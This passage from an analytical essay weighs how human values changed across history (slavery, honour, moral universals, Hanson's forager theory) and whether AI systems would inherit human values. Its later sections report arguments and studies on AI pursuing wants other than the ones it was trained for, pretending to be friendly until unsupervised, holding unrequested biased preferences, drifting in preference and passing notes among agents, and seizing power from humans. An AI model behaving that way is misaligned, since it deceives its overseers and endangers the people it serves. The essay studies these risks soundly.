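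Aristotle's evaluative premises are harder to refute. Someone could grant that slaves deliberate as well as anyone and still hold that the leisure of a few excellent men is worth the servitude of many. Few slaveholders had a theory like Aristotle's, but freeing a slave always meant some loss for the master, and a master who counts his own comfort above another person's whole life differs from us in what he values. So even if nearly everyone in history would have freed a slave when it helped the slave and harmed nobody, it wouldn't follow that only beliefs about benefits and harms have changed. Some people also valued the hierarchy itself. In December 1860 William Harris, Mississippi's envoy to Georgia, said that his state would rather see every white man, woman and child perish than accept equality with black people. False beliefs about race surely contributed to that attitude, but it doesn't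 seem to have been a calculation that better information would have reversed.

How slavery ended might show whether reflection led people to oppose it. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery once its sugar colonies had lost their economic importance. The philosopher William MacAskill rejects such economic explanations in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He notes that slavery was still profitable when Britain abolished it, and that the government paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of its annual spending. MacAskill draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that many Britons disliked slavery long before anyone organized against it. In Brown's account, the American Revolution made opposing the slave trade a way to claim moral standing, and a small group of campaigners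 seized the opportunity. Without them, slavery might have lasted much longer.

Brown's account partly supports both sides. If many people already thought slavery wrong, abolition did not require a new fundamental value, which fits Grace and Mowshowitz's view. But if people did not act on that disapproval until a war made it useful, reflection did not drive abolition, which fits Hanson's view that reason is a weak cause of value change. English history also suggests that reason is a weak cause. Slavery had died out in England by about 1200, but four and a half centuries later English planters in the Caribbean built a society on it because sugar was profitable. Mowshowitz's claim about what people would endorse if they thought carefully is compatible with Hanson's claim about what they will in fact come to value.

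### Values that were lost

Abolition is a favourable case for anyone who thinks earlier people would approve of us, because it helped people who plainly wanted help. When Mowshowitz asked which changes earlier people would reject even on reflection, Hanson named other changes: we no longer worship their gods or honour their family lines, and we talk back to elders and authorities, indulge ourselves, and put romance ahead of duty to family.

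Mowshowitz replied that most of these old values had been necessary for prosperity and social order, and that ancient worship was largely a transaction. Someone who made offerings to Apollo for practical reasons would stop once he learned that the offerings did nothing. Hanson answered that most people did not see their attitudes to marriage, family, war and death as means to an end, whatever purpose those attitudes served.

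A passage in the *Analects* of Confucius supports Hanson here. A disciple, Zai Wo, proposes cutting the mourning for a parent from three years to one, arguing that three years of neglect would ruin the rites and music. He is treating the mourning period as a derived value. Confucius asks whether he would feel at ease eating fine rice and wearing brocade so soon after the death. Zai Wo says he would, and Confucius tells him to go ahead, then calls him inhumane once he has left the room. Yet Confucius then justifies the custom by saying that parents carry a child in their arms for its first three years. A modern reader who would never mourn for so long can still recognize the gratitude, and may conclude that only its expression has changed.

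Changing views of honour are harder to explain as new applications of the same values. A man from a feuding society could know all the relevant facts, and concede that our courts are fairer and more efficient than revenge, yet still despise us for letting officials avenge our insults. The decline of extended family ties benefited some people, such as daughters who could choose their husbands and strangers who got jobs that would once have gone to a nephew. An elder who learned this might give those benefits some weight, but it's hard to see why he would have to give them as much weight as we do.

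### Whether anyone can test for a constant core

Hanson treats new "values" as subgoals of a deeper goal, perhaps the respect of one's associates, and so concedes that there must be some core. He admits in *Old Folks See Culture Change* that a wish for respect cannot guide a whole society's choices and that few people would openly embrace it. He also thought that changing values posed a deep challenge to standard decision theory. One reader replied that they pose no such challenge, because what people call their values need not be what the theory means by "values".

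*Most Progress Not In Morals*, another of Hanson's posts, comes close to a second concession. He argues there that the steady trends in norms over the last few centuries more likely reflect attitudes that naturally depend on wealth than humans suddenly learning how to learn about norms. He similarly told Grace that farming pushed people into obedience and hierarchy, and that growing wealth has let them drift partly back to the habits of foragers. If so, people's underlying dispositions have stayed the same but produce different attitudes in poverty and in plenty, which is close to what Grace was saying.

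The respect theory is hard to test. It seems to fail for Benjamin Lay, who denounced slave-owning among his fellow Quakers in Pennsylvania until they disowned him in 1738. A defender could say that Lay wanted the respect of God, or of better Quakers, but then any behaviour would fit the theory. *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* (2023), a reply to Hanson, preserves a core of fundamental values in a different way, by classing nearly every value that humans do not share with other species as instrumental. It grants that the line is blurred, since even sex can look like an end or a means depending on the culture. A core this small may well have stayed constant, but only because justice, piety and perhaps even music are counted as applications of it.

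*ProgressGym* (2024) trained language models on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st and compared the values they expressed on 19 dimensions. Some groups of dimensions changed gradually across the centuries, with occasional sharp shifts. On moral foundations, a set of broad concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty, the models stayed similar throughout. This is some evidence that basic moral concerns last, although the models started from a modern one and may have kept some of its values. But the categories are so broad that an inquisitor and a human rights lawyer could both score high on care and fairness while disagreeing about whether to execute heretics.

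A claim about core values can be tested if it specifies particular values and their rough weight. A commenter on Grace's post *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk* at least named some: a child's laughter, music, dance, stories, sunshine on the skin, a good meal. Historians could look for people who cared nothing for these. They could also check whether concern for strangers, animals or the family name has kept the same weight over time. The evidence of bear-baiting, slavery and honour indicates that it has not. The deeper value that Hanson concedes could survive all of those changes, because people have earned their neighbours' respect by burning heretics as well as by feeding the poor.

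## Whether human nature limits the change, and whether AI would share the limits

Hanson's critics rely on the premises that biology keeps human values within limits and that an AI's values could fall outside them. If biology set no such limits, our descendants' values could become as strange as any machine's. And if AI were bound by the same limits as humans, its values need not be any stranger than those of our descendants.

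### Values found in nearly every society

If biology limits values, some values should turn up wherever people live. John Locke wrote in 1690 that almost every moral rule was slighted or condemned by some society. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) looked for such societies. They theorise that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, some evolved and some invented. They used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods, and respecting what others already possess. They predicted that every society would consider all seven good.

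They tested this on 60 societies, chosen from a large archive of ethnographies to be as independent of each other as possible. They drew 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from the material on these societies. Two of them marked whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad, and a third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, checked the relevant ones. In 961 of 962 observations the behaviour counted as good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people could admire open theft because it showed the thief was not afraid of the owner. Seven other passages about Chuuk treat respect for property as good.

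In *Moral universals* (2024), Alfano, Cheong and Curry extended the search to 256 societies, including the original 60. They compiled a list of words for each value, such as "clan" for family and "birthright" for property, and had a computer count them in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. They used the counts to estimate which paragraphs a human coder would have marked. The table gives the share of societies in which each method found each value.

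| Value | Human coders, 60 societies | Word count, same 60 | Word count, all 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Group loyalty | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery (word count adds generosity) | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

The word count produces many false positives. In the original 60 societies, it flagged 579 paragraphs for family values, 469 of them wrongly, where human coders had found 138. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that because paragraphs from the other 196 societies score about the same as those from the original 60, the true frequencies are probably similar too. The larger study therefore covers more societies but doesn't add much certainty.

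The human coding also has gaps. The average society showed only 4.4 of the seven values, and the coders found praise for fairness in just nine societies. Thin records probably explain much of this, because societies with more paragraphs in the archive showed more of the values. But the coders also counted any mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, which made positive results easier to get than negative ones. In spot checks, Alfano and colleagues found an ethnographer's report that the !Kung of southern Africa do not value fighting and have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity. They read such cases as one moral value giving way to another.

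Even with these weaknesses, the two studies make Locke's view hard to maintain. They are much weaker evidence against Hanson, because people can share a list of values and still rank them differently. Curry and colleagues had the impression that family came before group in some societies and after it in others, but they could not measure this. The philosopher David Wong, commenting on their paper, gives an example of different rankings within one tradition. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while a later Confucian, Xunzi, held that a son should follow what is right rather than follow his father.

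The categories are also broad enough to hide large changes. Curry and colleagues counted avenging a relative's death as helping kin, and both revenge and forgiveness as reciprocity. A society that gave up feuding and began accepting apologies could keep the same score. Curry and colleagues also note that societies differed in who could own what, and that in some, people could own each other. A society that abolished slavery would still count as respecting property.

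A shared list also doesn't settle who is owed good treatment. The coding instructions describe respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least". Among the Bedouin, according to one ethnography that Alfano and colleagues quote, taking an enemy's cattle is something to be proud of. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) found that people tend to condemn a wrong less when it happened far away or long ago. So our descendants could be brave, loyal to their families, and respectful of each other's property, and still treat people like us as outsiders to whom they owe nothing.

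It is also unclear whether biology produced the list. The psychologist Paul Bloom, another commentator, objected that Curry and colleagues did not say which values are innate and which are learned. If the values persist because people everywhere need relatives, allies and trading partners, they may last only as long as those needs do. Bloom also mentioned utilitarian friends who deny that kinship has special moral weight, and anarchists who reject deference. Curry and colleagues replied that such people are outliers. They are today, but Benjamin Lay was also an outlier when the Quakers disowned him, and the Quakers later adopted his opposition to slavery.

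### Strong biases and the pull of forager life

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, defends a more cautious version of the first premise. He thinks human biology creates very strong biases toward certain values, and perhaps hard limits, and that AI systems need not have the same biases. Hanson sees no obvious limits. He adds that genetic engineering will allow more change, and that emulations of human brains would inherit our plasticity and could be modified further.

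A bias makes some values easier to teach and keep than others. For example, many Israeli kibbutzim had children sleep in communal houses away from their parents, as part of an attempt to weaken the family. The practice lasted for decades, but parents pressed to have their children at home, and the kibbutzim had given it up by the end of the 1990s.

Genetic engineering could eventually remove such biases, but anyone who makes this argument accepts that human nature now includes them. The first parents to choose their children's genes would have ordinary human preferences, which should slow the change, though a long series of small steps could still make human nature very strange.

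Hanson's explanation of modern values supports Garfinkel more than his remark about limits suggests. Since 2010 he has argued, as he did to Grace, that farming pushed people away from forager ways and that wealth is letting them return. In his account, mobile forager bands had no social classes, made decisions by talking, and joined forces against anyone who tried to dominate them. In *Staying Like Foragers* (2026) he writes that weak selection has allowed a drift back to forager habits, which DNA makes "still more natural than farmer alternatives". One reader asked how anyone knows that people were egalitarian before 12,000 years ago. The evidence comes largely from recent foragers, who may not be typical of ancient ones.

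To test the theory, Hanson asked three language models to find 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods, and to score each as toward forager ways, toward farmer ways, or neither. Averaged over the models, the share of classifiable changes toward forager ways was 37% for 1400 to 1726, 59% for 1726 to 1826, 65% for 1826 to 1926, and 89% for 1926 to 2026. In a second post, *Toward-Forager Predictions*, he adds that the models could classify 81% of the changes in the last century, so roughly 72 of every 100 changes were toward forager ways, 9 toward farmer ways, and 19 neither.

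The pattern fits the theory, since the shift begins around when growth took off. But the method is weak. The same models chose the changes and scored them, and their training data may have included Hanson's earlier posts or similar theories. A reader of the second post objected that three models trained on overlapping data amount to one instrument, and that nobody knows what share of arbitrary changes they would label forager-like. The count also gives a change in table manners the same weight as the end of serfdom. At best, the numbers show that the theory matches how models trained on modern writing describe Western history.

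If the theory is right, it supports the critics' first premise. Values that revert when pressure eases have an inherited default, and knowing that default helps to predict where they will go. Hanson himself uses the theory to predict 15 trends for the next century, including looser sexual norms, less marriage, less militarism, more redistribution, and less cruelty to convicts and animals. The language models gave these trends an average chance of 67%, though their ranking of the trends had almost no correlation (-0.06) with that of the people Hanson polled. Many people would dislike some of these trends, but none is alien, since all have defenders today.

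In his October 2026 post *Mistaking Context for Virtue*, Hanson asked readers to imagine giving a large group of elites from 1700 today's technology, wealth and economic options. If they would soon live and judge much as we do, that too would support the critics.

The theory also implies that competition can override a human default for a long time. By Hanson's account, farming kept people from forager ways for some ten thousand years because societies that farmed and obeyed outcompeted the rest. Something similar would happen again if, as he expects, groups like the Amish and the Haredim replace us. The evidence therefore supports the strong biases Garfinkel describes, but not limits tight enough to guarantee a future we would like.

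### What an AI would inherit

The second premise is easy to accept as a claim about what is possible. Hanson agrees that AI not copied from a human brain could in principle have any values. The dispute is about which values AIs will have in practice.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that training does not determine what a mature AI will want. Training rewards behaviour, and many different wants can produce the same behaviour while the AI is weak and supervised. Those wants may lead to different behaviour later, when the AI has options it never had in training. In passages quoted in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, they suggest that an AI trained to be obedient might come to want something that only resembles obedience, and might invent that thing once it had the power, much as humans invented sucralose to replace sugar. They expect a mind whose psychology is "almost absolutely different"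 from anything that humans evolved and then developed through culture.

Hanson doubts that nothing can be predicted about AIs from their training, or that people will lose all influence over them after an early stage. He expects a long period in which people watch how AIs behave and reward what they like. He also makes a positive case in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, where he uses "genes" for whatever shapes the behaviour of a creature and its descendants, and says that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AIs tendencies to express and value such things as laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty, because they want AIs that can share our world. When AIs help to build better AIs, they will tend to pass on these tendencies.

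Language models start closer to us than an arbitrary mind would, because they learn by predicting vast amounts of human writing. Shalizi and Farrell (2026), in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, base their whole description of AI agents on this fact. But learning what people value is different from valuing it. A novelist can write a convincing murderer without sharing the murderer's values, and a con artist needs to understand his victim's values well but doesn't have to share them.

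People disagree about how far anyone can predict the results of training. When Hanson's review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, was reposted on a forum in January 2026, Falk Lieder replied that the taste for sucralose was predictable, because any creature with limited powers will have crude detectors for useful things such as sugar, and new stimuli that resemble those things will set the detectors off. On this view, developers could foresee many similar failures in AI and guard against them. Erich Grunewald answered that this reasoning works for sweeteners but not for peacocks' tails, poetry, chess or monasticism, which nobody could have derived from natural selection. Grunewald seems right about those particular outcomes, but Lieder's argument still gives developers some idea of where to look for failures, which is more than Yudkowsky and Soares allow.

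Another participant quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AI to dogs. People control which dogs reproduce and have bred most of them to be friendly, and people likewise decide which AI systems to develop and release. The comparison is encouraging, but it is weakest where Yudkowsky and Soares are most worried, because a dog does not know that it is being bred and cannot pretend to be friendly until the breeder has gone. Dogs also descend from social mammals that already bonded with their companions, so breeders had an existing trait to build on.

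Hanson's second reason for expecting AIs to have human-like values is that they will fill roles designed for people, under the same laws and incentives. Carlsmith calls this part of the case "under-argued" and objects that Hanson infers too quickly that AIs trained to fit into the human economy will have relevantly similar values. A mercenary, for example, can fill a soldier's role without a soldier's patriotism. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson too readily assumes that laws against violence will keep protecting humans if AIs hold most of the hard power. This second objection applies even if AIs do absorb human values, since humans have often seized what weaker people owned.

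### Resemblance and its causes

Early attempts to measure what language models value suggest that the models inherit their values from humans. In the 2023 paper *Which Humans?*, Mohammad Atari, Joseph Henrich and colleagues gave one of OpenAI's GPT models questions from the World Values Survey. Its answers were closest to those of people in WEIRD societies, and they were less like the answers from countries that differed more culturally from the United States. The model had picked up the values of the people who write most of the internet.

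In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked AI models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether a single ranking could explain each model's choices. The choices of more capable models fitted a single ranking better. Some rankings included preferences that no developer had asked for, such as valuing lives in some countries above lives in others. These values may have formed on their own, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But a forced choice can make an indifferent respondent appear to have a preference, and valuing foreigners' lives unequally is also found in human culture.

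Today's AI agents work for long periods with little supervision, so it also matters whether their values stay stable. Hall and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, studied what they call preference drift in such agents. In one session, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a note warning a future worker about systems that enforce rules arbitrarily and advising it to remember "the feeling of having no voice". Trade unionists make similar complaints, and the model very likely learned the form of this one from human writing. But a human worker's resentment also comes from exhaustion, lost time and a family to feed, and the note doesn't show that the model has any counterpart to these. Agents that pass notes to each other could also accumulate a culture of their own, with no human in between.

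All these measurements concern how closely AI values resemble human values now. Hanson's comparison also requires that AI values keep resembling them about as closely as our descendants' values will. Whether they do depends on what sustains them. Suppose two people eat no meat, one because it disgusts her and the other because it is expensive. If meat becomes cheap, only the second has a reason to start eating it. Human values rest on culture, but also on long childhoods, dependence on other people, and bodies that feel pain. An AI trained on human writing gets only the culture, and keeps it for as long as its training and circumstances favour it.

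If Hanson's forager theory is right, people drift back toward inherited dispositions when pressure eases, and those dispositions come from DNA, the part of the human inheritance that AIs do not receive. An AI released from the pressures of training might keep its human culture, or it might drift toward some unknown default of its own. We have no record of AIs comparable to the human record of ten thousand years of farming followed by a partial return to forager values.

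Human values are held in place partly by forces outside individual minds. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human participation. A state that depends on its people for taxes has to keep them reasonably productive and content, whereas a state funded by taxes on AI profits does not. As AIs take over work, decisions, art and even companionship, that dependence would weaken even if no AI seized power. The argument is about incentives, and history offers only partial parallels, such as states funded by oil. It also weakens the critics' case in one respect, because human values too would lose one of their supports, and people raised among AI companions and AI-made culture might drift further than any earlier generation.

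Hanson can answer that people will go on rewarding the AIs they like and replacing those they don't, so AIs will keep benefiting from having human-like values. That may work as long as humans control the rewards. But this answer depends on humans continuing to influence what AIs want, rather than on AIs staying like us by inheritance, as children do. Hanson would distinguish such influence, which employers also have over their staff, from the "mind-control" he accuses AI's critics of seeking. The distinction is real, but both sides would then be arguing over how much control to use.
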